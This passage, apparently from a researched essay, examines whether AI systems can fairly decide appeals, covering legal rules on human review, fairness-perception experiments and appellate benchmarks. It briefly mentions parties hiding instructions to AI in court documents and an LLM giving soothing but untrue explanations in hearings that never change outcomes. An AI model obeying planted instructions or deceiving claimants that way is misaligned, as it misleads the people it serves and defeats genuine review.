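| Rule | What the human must do | May the human work for the body that decided first? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene, with the power to change the decision according to regulators | Yes |
| French law on administrative appeals | Ensure that the decision does not rest on the algorithm alone | Yes |
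| UK Act of 2025 | Intervene if the person asks | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Oversee the system and be able to override it | Yes |
| European Convention, Article 6 | Examine the case properly, if the tribunal has to be human | No |

Article 22 gives a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that made the decision, and the British Act uses the same phrase. In France, people can address an administrative appeal to the office that refused them. Article 6 requires independence but does not mention humans, while the rules that expressly require a human allow that person to be one of the agency's own employees. Ana would have to go on to a court to be sure of a reviewer who is both human and independent.

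The board that rejected Tsfayo's appeal would probably have met Article 22's standard for human intervention, even though the European Court of Human Rights found that the board was not independent.

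## Do people accept review by an AI as fair?

Rules that require a human reviewer may partly reflect what the public asks for. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyzed submissions to policymakers about challenging algorithmic decisions and found that they emphasize the need for human review. Few address whether procedures designed to catch human mistakes will also catch a machine's. The paper uses a heading to question whether this emphasis on human review amounts to "Humanity-fetishism". People may believe that human review upholds dignity, distrust algorithms, or simply want the procedures they already know.

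These motives support different views. People who think that only a human can uphold a claimant's dignity hold something like the essential view, while people who distrust algorithms might accept a trustworthy one, as the proxy view predicts. Preferring human review out of habit supports neither view. Several research groups have run experiments that help to separate the motives, mostly by asking people how fair a procedure seems. The results are evidence of perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a body has the right to decide.

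### A reviewer one can influence

People generally say they would rather have a human than an algorithm review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because people want to win, so they want control over the process, and they expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Interaction with the reviewer also mattered, because it let people influence the reviewer and ensure that the reviewer understood them.

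Wanting a reviewer one can sway fits neither view. On the essential view, the value of human reviewers does not come from their giving way, and on the proxy view, a reviewer who gives way is less independent and therefore worse. But "influence" can mean presenting evidence or winning sympathy. Ana wants to influence her reviewer by describing the conversation with her manager, which is what a hearing is for. A colleague who resigned on a whim may hope that a human will feel sorry for him. A link between desire for control and a preference for humans doesn't show which kind of influence people want. Researchers could find out by giving some participants a strong case and others a hopeless one. If those with hopeless cases want a human just as much, they are probably not hoping for a more careful reading of the evidence.

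It is also doubtful that machines are harder to influence than people. Shenzhen's guide for courts warns that parties may hide instructions to the AI in their documents, and the AAA's simulator lets a contractor test arguments until one wins in the simulation.

### What a human is worth to a job seeker

Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who conducted it, according to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*. This fits poorly with the essential view, on which the reviewer's humanity should matter most. However, such rankings depend on the options people see, and speed will matter more when the choice is between a day and a month than when it is between one hour and two.

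In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a *choice experiment* with 1,919 American job seekers, who each chose between two hiring systems eight times. The systems varied in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they included an explanation, the option of a human from the start, a human re-review after rejection, or an independent audit for bias. Choosing between whole systems spared participants from having to say how much they valued each feature, which most people can't do reliably. Because the researchers combined the features at random, they could separate the effect of each one.

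The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect*, the change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes and the others vary at random.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10 instead of 30 per cent of qualified applicants | +28.5 points |
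| A human decides among those the AI lets through, instead of AI alone | +25.7 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Option of a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

In one of the pairs, system A used AI alone to decide, wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In system B, a human decided after AI suggestions, 30 per cent of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and applicants got an explanation. Everything else was the same. If the effects simply add up, B gains 28.7 points for the human and 12.8 for the explanation, and loses 28.5 for the errors. That puts it 13 points above an even split, so about 63 per cent of people should choose B, although it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants.

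This is the best evidence here for something like the essential view, because the experiment stated the error rate and people still wanted a human. But a choice experiment controls only for the information people are given. Someone who reads "human decides" may assume that the human will be accountable for mistakes or notice an unusual career, which are reasons a defender of the proxy view would recognise. The averages also combine how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, so a positive average doesn't prove that a majority wants it.

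Wang and colleagues also tested why people value appeals. If an appeal matters only because it corrects mistakes, it should matter more in a system that makes more of them. If its value were proportional to the error rate and averaged 15.6 points, it would rise by about 16 points, from about 8 at an error rate of 10 per cent to 23 at 30 per cent. The researchers found no significant change and could rule out one of more than 3 points in either direction. The value of the audit and that of the option of a human from the start also stayed within the 5-point limit on change that the team had set in advance. Human involvement fell outside that limit, but the researchers found no support for any of the four features gaining value as errors rose.

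The study concludes that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. That counts against a narrow proxy view, in which review is only a way to correct errors. It counts less against the broader proxy view, which also includes independence and accountability, because these need not become more valuable as the error rate rises. There are also more mundane explanations. The description did not include how often the re-review succeeded, so participants could not work out what it was worth. And an applicant who deserved rejection might still want another chance.

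Every appeal in this experiment went to a human, so we can't tell from the results how much job seekers would value an appeal to a second AI system. But they cared much more about being able to appeal themselves than about an audit of the whole system, and an AI-run forum with only system-level oversight would give Ana nothing she could use after losing. The comparison is a little unfair to oversight because the audit looked for bias between groups, not for mistakes in general.

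### Does a hearing before a machine help?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), an American study, is the most direct test of whether better procedure can close the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges. It used three short stories in which a man loses his case: an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, he is denied bail on a drugs charge, or he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

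In the first experiment, with 1,710 people in September 2020, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points less fair than the human. The second, with 5,086 people in March 2021, used only the bail scenario and found a gap of 0.58 points. Offering a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and making the decision traceable raised it by 0.30.

Together, the two improvements are worth 0.58, the same as the gap. Chen and colleagues accordingly found no significant difference between an algorithm that held a hearing and gave a traceable decision and a human who did neither, a result they call *algorithmic offsetting*. But the improvements helped human judges about as much as machines, so a human who did both was still seen as fairer. The hearing helped the human slightly more (0.36 against 0.23), although that difference could be due to chance.

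Whether the gap closes therefore depends on what the AI hearing replaces. If Ana would otherwise have a tribunal member who hears her and explains the result, the AI hearing still looks less fair. If she would otherwise have an official who reads her file and sends a form letter, it might look just as fair. If it is cheap, it may also be the only hearing an agency is willing to pay for.

Still, a hearing before a machine raised the rating, which should not have happened if people thought that only a human could hear someone.

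The researchers also asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, how well it understood John, and whether John would feel that he had been able to speak. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the gap, thoroughness 27 per cent, understanding 12 per cent, and having a voice 2 per cent. This favours the proxy view, since beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness can change when machines improve. But the method relies on an assumption nobody can verify, that apart from trust in legal authorities, which the researchers adjusted for, no trait affects both the beliefs and the fairness rating. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may call it inaccurate for that reason. If the shares can be added together, which the method does not guarantee, roughly 30 per cent of the gap remains unexplained and could reflect the essential view.

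Fairness ratings depended more on the type of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator in the camera dispute averaged about 3.6, while the algorithm that sentenced John for manslaughter averaged about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court, though the two stories differ in so many ways that this comparison is only a hint. The gap between human and algorithmic decision-makers did not grow significantly when more was at stake. People objected to an algorithm about as much in a dispute over a smudged lens as in one over ten extra years in prison.

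### How much the human has to do

Experiments that compare a human with a machine don't cover most real forums, where the two share the work. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) tested four arrangements with 1,598 Americans, using stories about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The scale again ran from 1 to 7.

- When a human decided without an algorithm, the average rating was 4.89.
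- When an algorithm gave its assessment and the human always did a full analysis as well, it was 5.20.
- When the human usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did an analysis, it was 4.84.
- When the algorithm decided and no human could override it, it was 4.64.

Participants rated the careful combination highest and the machine alone lowest, but the differences were small and every average was above the midpoint. The third arrangement, which is the closest to a referee who signs most drafts after a quick look, was rated about as highly as a human who did all the work, with no statistically significant difference. An agency that wanted public acceptance as cheaply as possible could therefore keep a human who does little. The extra analysis did earn a higher rating, so participants cared about what the human did. But they had read a plain description of the human's work, whereas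 a claimant in Nevada sees only the signature.

Accuracy explained less here than in the robot court experiments. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for participants' accuracy ratings, the careful combination's lead over the human alone shrank from 0.25 to 0.11, but the machine's deficit fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. People seem to have liked the combination largely because they expected it to make fewer mistakes, and disliked the machine for some other reason. They may have wanted a person to decide. But they had also read that nobody could override the algorithm, so they may have objected to having no way to correct it. An algorithm whose decisions another body could overturn would have been a better test of the essential view.

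Two smaller European studies tested more specifically what human involvement adds. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a story about an algorithm that decides on loans for either a home or a holiday. The right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed or how informed people felt, and further analysis suggested that it might make the process look less consistent and more biased. With few participants and many versions of the story, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from oversight. The human's role was also limited to cases where the algorithm was unsure.

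Two years later, a team with half the same members got a more favourable result when a human was part of the process. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers, then tested 223 people with a story about a city that looks for illegal holiday lets. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and probably had more integrity. Whether the algorithm followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference, nor did whether its data were public.

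People seemed to see the arrangement with a human as fairer because they expected it to do the job more ably and honestly. They also rated it as more benevolent, but benevolence, which one might expect to be the most distinctively human quality, did not seem to explain why they found it fairer. If that is right, it supports the proxy view, although the doubts about explaining one rating by another in the robot court study apply here too.

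In some experiments people have thought the machine fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite several.

- Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a human university admissions committee.
- In work by Araujo and colleagues (2020), algorithms had the advantage when the consequences were severe, which is the opposite of what many lawyers would expect.
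- Miller and Keiser (2021) showed Black participants a picture suggesting that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police. These participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer.

The last result makes sense if people want impartiality and only sometimes expect it from a human. Tiga Tsfayo might have preferred a machine too if she had known that her appeal would go to councillors from the council that would have to pay. A preference that reverses when the human looks partial is hard to reconcile with the claim that most people hold the essential view. It doesn't refute the view itself, because its defenders can say that a biased human isn't a proper reviewer either.

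### What these ratings can and cannot show

The ratings have a weakness as a test of the essential view, which treats a human as a necessary condition. A fairness scale combines everything into one score, so a hearing can make up for a missing human. Someone might give an AI hearing 5 out of 7 for fairness and still insist that Ana has not had her appeal. It would be better to ask whether the procedure counts as an appeal at all, or to count how many people give the machine the lowest score however good the procedure is. Both Chen and colleagues and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach have published their data, so anyone could make that count. A small group would suggest that the essential view is a minority conviction, and a large one would suggest that the averages hide a real obstacle.

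All the participants were also responding to hypothetical decisions. Nobody lost bail or a loan, and most of the people who rated a decision were judging what happened to a stranger. Wang and colleagues note that people affected by a decision react differently from observers. To make their study more realistic, they recruited people who were looking for work and asked which system they would want to judge them, but no job depended on their choices. People who lose real cases also tend to judge a procedure by its result, and few of them will have chosen their forum from a table of features.

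The robot court results are a problem because they date from before most people had used a chatbot. The algorithm in the stories used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques", which does not sound like something one can talk to. An LLM could ask Ana follow-up questions and answer her arguments, which might make the hearing more convincing. But the participants who saw a traceable decision read that anyone could follow it through a flowchart and see what would change the result, which the researchers distinguished from simply giving reasons. An LLM gives reasons easily, but they do not reliably show how it reached its result, so it may not get the 0.30 points.

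Familiarity with AI could raise or lower people's opinion of it. People get used to machines that work, but earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that they abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Many offices used AI by 2026, yet the job seekers in that year's experiment still valued a human decision about as much as a cut in the error rate from 30 to 10 per cent. The experiment measured choices, not fairness ratings, so it can't show whether the gap in perceived fairness has widened or narrowed since 2021.

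Evidence about LLMs as judges and about opinion outside Western countries is much thinner. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Fine and colleagues in which 1,800 people preferred judges who relied on expertise alone, but the experiment covered only human judges, with or without AI. Zhang and Xu also argue that Chinese culture is more receptive to consistent machine decisions than American culture is. Their main example is Shenzhen's adoption of LLMs, but a court's decision to install software is weak evidence of what its litigants think. The robot court, government and hiring experiments all used American participants, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to places where people expect different things from a judge.

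Public opinion matters in practice even if it does not decide who is right. People who think a procedure is unfair may be less willing to obey its rulings, as Chen and colleagues point out. They may also be less willing to use it. If an agency replaced its tribunal with an AI system, fewer people might appeal, which would leave more wrong refusals uncorrected even if the system decided every appeal well. Appeals could also rise, since someone who dreads a tribunal might happily type an objection at home. A trial could measure the effect by counting appeals, without asking people how fair they thought the procedure was.

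High ratings, however, do not show that people have had a genuine review. Research on human decision-makers that Wang and colleagues cite found that people think a procedure fairer when they can speak, even if they speak too late to change the decision. Such a hearing fails the most basic condition of review, which is that it can change the decision. Chen and colleagues see the same danger with machines, which could hold long hearings that never affect the outcome and give soothing but untrue explanations. An LLM could do both at almost no cost. An agency could give Ana an hour with a patient, courteous system that repeats her account back to her accurately and then upholds every refusal. Before learning the result, she might well rate it above a tribunal member who interrupted her but went on to award her the 1,200 euros.

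## How well do AI systems decide appeals?

Most appeals fail, so an AI system that upheld every refusal would agree with the courts most of the time and do well on a simple test of accuracy. To learn whether a system can really review a decision, researchers have to check whether it finds the mistakes, which they have only recently begun to do.

### What an appeal adds to the task

Most tests of legal AI give a model the facts of a case and ask for the verdict. Someone hearing an appeal starts from a ruling and its reasons, and has to weigh them against the appellant's objections and any new evidence. Suppose Ana appeals with a text message in which her manager tells her not to come back. The reviewer has to decide whether the message is authentic, if so, whether the finding that she resigned still holds, and whether anything else in the file supports the refusal. A model that only rereads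 the file and makes a new decision does not weigh the original ruling against Ana's objection, and may never answer that objection.

Two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) pair Chinese first-court judgments with the judgments on appeal. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Chinese appeal court can reassess both the facts and the law and accept new evidence. The court normally keeps to the points the appellant raises, though it may look at the whole case, and its judgment is final. That puts Chinese appeals towards the rehearing end of Shapiro's scale, so the benchmark results may not carry over to American appeals, where judges mostly take the facts as given.

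### AppellateGen

In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from 4.7 million published documents from 2021 to 2024 and matched 7,351 first rulings with their appeals. Appeal courts reversed 10.7 per cent of these rulings, close to the national rate of 10 to 11 per cent from 2021 to 2023.

The model receives the first judgment and any new facts from the appeal, and has to write the appeal judgment. The input has no separate statement of the grounds of appeal, so the model has to infer what the appellant is complaining about, which a judge doesn't have to do. But the task is much easier than a judge's in another respect, because the new facts come from the appeal court's own judgment, so human judges have already decided which evidence to believe. In Ana's case, the model would be given as an established fact that the manager sent the message.

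Yang and colleagues also built a system that divides the work among four AI agents.

1. An agent compares the first ruling with the new facts and lists the disputed issues.
2. Another searches a database of statutes for the ten closest articles and keeps the relevant ones.
3. Another predicts whether the court will affirm or reverse, and explains why.
4. The last writes the judgment from everything the others produced.

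The test set contained 1,000 appeals, exactly half of which the court had reversed, so a reviewer that always affirmed would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Correct on affirm or reverse, working alone | With the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, largest version | 61.4 per cent | 67.2 per cent |
| Qwen3, middle version | 60.4 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| Qwen3, smallest version | 57.9 per cent | 61.3 per cent |
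| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5 per cent | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.8 per cent | not tested |
| Wisdom Interrogatory (legal model) | 37.3 per cent | not tested |
| DISC-LawLLM (legal model) | 35.2 per cent | not tested |

Dividing the work added three to six points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well alone. The two models with special legal training scored worse than chance. Since the question had only two possible answers, this probably means the models often failed to give a clear ruling. Huang and colleagues, who tested the same two models, attribute their poor performance to an inability to take in long documents.

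Even the best system wrote mediocre judgments. Another LLM graded them at about 2.5 out of 5 on average, and its grades correlated strongly with those of four legal experts on a sample of 50. When Yang and colleagues removed the agents that list the issues and search the statutes, the output resembled the wording of real appeal judgments more closely, which they attribute to the system repeating the first ruling. Scoring systems by their resemblance to real judgments can therefore favor those that copy the decision under review.

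### The reviewer that always affirms

In the full AppellateGen collection, the court reversed about 107 of every 1,000 appeals. A system that always affirmed would agree with the court on the other 893, so its maker could truthfully claim 89 per cent accuracy even though the system never corrected a decision.

Let *r* be the share of appeals in which the first ruling was wrong, taking the court's word for that for now. Let *c* be the share of wrong rulings that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of sound rulings that it overturns by mistake. Then

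accuracy = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *f*).

Let *r* be the share of rulings that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong rulings a reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of sound rulings it overturns. A reviewer that always affirms has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, so its accuracy is 1 − *r*. Another reviewer is more accurate only if *r* × *c* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *f*. With *r* at 0.107, it must be more than eight times as likely to overturn a wrong ruling as a sound one. Correcting every mistake would add 10.7 percentage points to its accuracy, but overturning 12 per cent of sound rulings would cancel that gain. When reversals are rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom the reviewer intervenes. People appeal because they think the decision was wrong, and *c* measures how often a reviewer helps those who are right.

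AppellateGen's balanced test avoids this problem, but its accuracy score doesn't show *c* and *f* separately. With equal numbers of wrong and sound rulings, accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *f*) / 2. The best score, 67.24 per cent, therefore means that *c* exceeds *f* by about 0.345. Reviewers with very different values of *c* and *f* could get that score.

| Reviewer | Wrong rulings caught, of 107 | Sound rulings overturned, of 893 | Agrees with the court, of 1,000 |
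|---|---|---|---|
| Always affirms | 0 | 0 | 893 |
| Scores 67.24, never overturns a sound ruling | 37 | 0 | 930 |
| Scores 67.24, equally good on both kinds | 72 | 293 | 672 |
| Scores 67.24, catches every wrong ruling | 107 | 585 | 415 |

An agency would want to know which of these reviewers it was buying. The one that is equally good on both kinds of decision makes about four wrong reversals for every mistake it corrects. In a dispute between neighbours, each wrong reversal takes something from a person who had rightly won. In a benefits appeal, the two errors do unequal harm, since a wrong refusal may leave Ana unable to pay her rent, while a wrong award costs the agency 1,200 euros. That is a reason to give *c* more weight, but *f* still matters, because a reviewer that reversed every decision would also correct every mistake.

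The reversal rate also matters, because it determines how often a system would agree with reviewers by affirming every decision. Such a system would have agreed with the EU's certified dispute bodies in only 48 per cent of the platform cases they closed in early 2025.

### AppealCase

Huang and colleagues collected 10,000 pairs of civil judgments, about a tenth of them labour disputes, and chose them so that half ended in reversal. They asked 20 models to predict whether and why the appeal court would reverse, pick the relevant laws from ten options, predict whether each original claim would succeed on appeal, and write the court's reasoning.

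The models did worst at predicting reversals. This task was harder than the one in AppellateGen because the model also had to say whether the first court had gone wrong on the facts or on the law. Huang and colleagues scored it by *F1*, which combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of the true answers it finds, and runs from 0 to 100. No model scored above 44.6 in the 5,481 appeals without new information, and the best reached 57.4 in the 4,519 with new information. These scores aren't comparable with AppellateGen's percentages.

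Models did better on the other tasks. The best reached an F1 of 83.7 for choosing laws, and predicted 70.9 per cent of claims correctly. But the appeal court's account of the facts usually includes a summary of the first judgment, with the laws it cited and its result, so the models' input usually contained much of the answer.

A far smaller model, which Huang and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the cases, beat all 20 at predicting reversals, with scores of 56.1 and 63.5. It may have learned to spot legal errors. It may also have learned which kinds of ruling Chinese courts tend to change, which could improve its predictions without any examination of the ruling itself. If courts often adjusted awards in traffic cases, for example, a model could raise its score by predicting a reversal in every traffic case without reviewing any of them.

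### LLMs in the judge's seat

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. GPT-4o's decisions, like those of law students in the same experiment, depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. GPT-4o was therefore not simply approving every ruling it was shown.

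Posner and Saran see this result as a weakness in GPT-4o. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the AI model Claude drafted and they edited, argues that experienced judges are generally better than students, so a machine that decides like a student lacks something. But the judges differed from the students partly because they were influenced by how likeable they found a man accused of war crimes, and the prosecution could fairly call that bias. Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026) describes the same result as that of a competent judge. Which reading is better depends on the appeal. Ignoring sympathy helps when the question is whether Ana signed a form under pressure. If her colleague claims that unpaid wages gave him good cause to resign, the reviewer needs some sense of what a worker can be expected to put up with, and strict rule-following may not supply it.

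*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported a further experiment. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

Models did far worse when they had to write a whole ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears challenges over public contracts. Experienced members of the chamber and judges marked the papers. The best ruling, by GPT-4.1, scored 37 out of 100. Across the models, 72 per cent of the facts were right, but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning was. One comment on GPT-4.1's ruling was that "it looks legitimate until you read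 it carefully", so a referee with half an hour to check such a draft could miss its errors.

### What sways a model

A reviewer who sees the first decision may give it too much weight. The closest tests of this in LLMs come from outside the law. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that including an earlier score shifted the grades that seven of eight models gave to texts, by widely varying amounts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes push a model's decision in opposite directions. It also cites Temkit (2026), in which earlier turns of a conversation shifted the judgments of 12 models, mostly on items they were uncertain about, as they would be about close appeals.

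An agency could test its system for deference to the original decision by giving it the same 500 closed appeals twice, with identical evidence, and counting how often the result changed. One version would state that the agency had refused the claim, and the other that it had granted it. Both should leave out the reasons for the original decision, because a reviewer may properly find them convincing.

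Evidence on whether irrelevant pressure sways AI systems is mixed. Xie, He and colleagues, in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, had five models set the awards in 10,000 real first-instance labour cases from China, with and without data on social media opinion about workers' grievances. For a worker to whom the court gave 10,000 yuan, DeepSeek V2.5 would on average have awarded about 14,000 without the data and 14,800 with it, while farui-plus would have gone from 18,500 to 38,700. However, the opinion data replaced a part of the prompt that told the models to apply labour law strictly, so some of the increase may come from the missing instruction.

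*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, that emotional stories barely changed LLMs' decisions on loans, medical triage and academic appeals. It measures the effect with *Cohen's h*, the size of a difference between two proportions. A rise in approvals from 50 to 65 per cent gives an *h* of about 0.3, which is at the low end of the effect such framing has on people. The effect on the models was around a hundred times smaller. The paper didn't test people on the same cases, but it cites 48 studies in which jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence were still swayed by it, with an *h* of 0.30 to 0.45. It also notes that other kinds of framing do affect LLMs.

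Human judges are a low standard for comparison. According to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), attractive defendants have received milder outcomes in criminal cases, and granting one asylum application made judges less likely to grant the next.

Arguments should sway a judge, but only up to a point. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four LLMs of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model set-ups acted as judge. Sides were assigned at random, so an advocate could win more than 50 per cent of the time over many trials only by arguing better. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest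 won between 63 and over 90 per cent against the weakest.

The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the least affected, at about 60 to 63 per cent. But Suttle and Lillis warn that a low figure can also mean that a model cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. They also gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. The gaps mostly stayed about the same size, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

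This means an agency's lawyers could beat Ana even if she has the better case, though using a strong LLM to write her appeal could reduce that disadvantage. As Suttle says, nobody knows whether human judges are harder to persuade, because finding out would require experimenting on judges.

### Human judges disagree too

Suttle and Lillis chose split decisions because a dissent shows that competent judges reached different conclusions from the same file and arguments. Terry Carney's colleagues on the Australian tribunal disagreed in the same way over whether averaging could prove a debt. A model whose decision differs from the court's in such a case is not necessarily wrong.

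This limits how high the benchmark scores can go. Suppose that, of 1,000 appeals, 900 are clear enough for every competent panel to agree and 100 are so close that a panel is equally likely to go either way. The court reverses 107 rulings, of which about 50 are close calls and 57 are clear mistakes. A second, equally good panel then hears all the appeals again. It reverses the 57 clear mistakes but only about 25 of the 50 close calls, which makes 82 of the 107, or 77 per cent. On a balanced test like AppellateGen's, it would score about 87 per cent even though it decided every clear appeal correctly. Neither benchmark had a second panel decide the same appeals, so we don't know how far a score of 67 falls short of what a human panel would get.

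AI models are also inconsistent. According to Suttle, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the same model, given the same facts and law, would often reach different conclusions on hard legal questions. Different models can also lean in opposite directions, so an agency's choice of model can tilt its decisions. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases.

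Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term always involves a value judgement, so a model cannot take the judge's choices out of legal interpretation. If they are right, agreement with a court shows that a model shares the court's values as well as its knowledge of the law.

### The court's answer as the right answer

Both benchmarks treat the appeal court's decision as correct. In China, that court may have run the same similar-case search as the first judge and missed the same mistake, in which case a model that spotted it would lose marks. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking experienced lawyers to judge a sample of cases where the model and the court disagreed, without telling them which answer came from the court. Neither benchmark includes rulings that the losing side never appealed, and AppellateGen also leaves out appeals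 that ended in mediation or withdrawal.

The scores probably also understate what AI can do now, because the models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. In AppellateGen, general ability mattered more than special legal training, and general ability has risen quickly. But better models will not help with appeals that could properly go either way. For close calls, Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Accuracy can't be his reason, because neither answer to a true toss-up is more accurate than the other.

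## Are there reasons of principle why the reviewer must be human?

Posner's wish to have a human flip the coin has nothing to do with accuracy, and defenders of the essential view also need a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. The more familiar argument, that people notice mistakes machines miss, holds only as long as people are better at finding mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgment that would still hold if machines caught mistakes just as well.

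Suppose Ana could take her appeal to an AI system more accurate and more independent than any human reviewer available to her. Anyone who holds the essential view has to explain why she should get the human anyway. Some arguments for the view, if they work, count as much against the software that first refused her as against the system that hears her appeal, while others concern only appeals. The arguments also differ in whether they require a human in every case, a human at the last stage, or only humans in charge of the system. An argument that requires only humans in charge is compatible with an AI-run forum.

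### Judging the work instead of the judge

The simplest case against requiring a human comes from the American law professor Eugene Volokh. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) would in principle accept software as a judge, even with no human judgment behind its opinions, if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and its operators could protect it against hacking. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), a panel of people would compare the opinions in a legal version of the Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. If the software's opinions are better, Volokh sees little reason to keep using human judges.

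A panel that reads only opinions would miss some of what matters on appeal. An opinion can be persuasive yet leave out the document that decides the case, which is why Mr Justice Moses would not take good reasoning as proof of an unbiased tribunal. Volokh could repair the test by giving the panel the file, or by checking whether the software catches known mistakes. Someone who holds the essential view would still reject the test, because on that view the state owes Ana more than a ruling.

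Volokh treats a ruling as something like a blood test, which few people mind having a machine read as long as the reading is right. Defenders of the essential view have to show that a ruling is at least partly like an apology. If software sends a perfectly worded apology without the offender's knowledge, nobody has apologised.

The fullest case against such reasons of principle is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the common standards of its industry. He argues that adding a human to such a tool often adds mistakes. He cites the US Supreme Court's 2005 decision to free federal judges from having to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then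 rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

Predicting whether someone will reoffend is different from finding out whether Ana's manager told her not to come back, because Ana knows something about that conversation that no database contains. Huq considers a similar case, in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. He answers that people whom the machine refused correctly will appeal too, that a human cannot easily tell them apart from those it refused wrongly, and that the state would do better to fix the machine.

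Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same argument with a case similar to Ana's. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of the labels were false. When people worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false, which the essay describes as not much better than a coin flip. It concludes that audits, not individual appeals, should deal with such failures.

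An audit would have helped everyone MiDAS accused, including people who never complained. But the figures suggest that human involvement roughly halved the share of false accusations, if the two groups of claims were similar. Someone with a large fraud penalty to pay also could not wait for a better system. Huq and the essay make a good case that human appeals can be a poor way to reduce errors overall, but they still have to answer people who value a human reviewer for other reasons.

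### Someone who can answer for the ruling

Meliniotis (2026) argues in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that English courts should not enforce a fully autonomous AI system's ruling in a construction dispute, even if both sides agreed in advance to obey it and the system were cleverer, more accurate and more consistent than any human.

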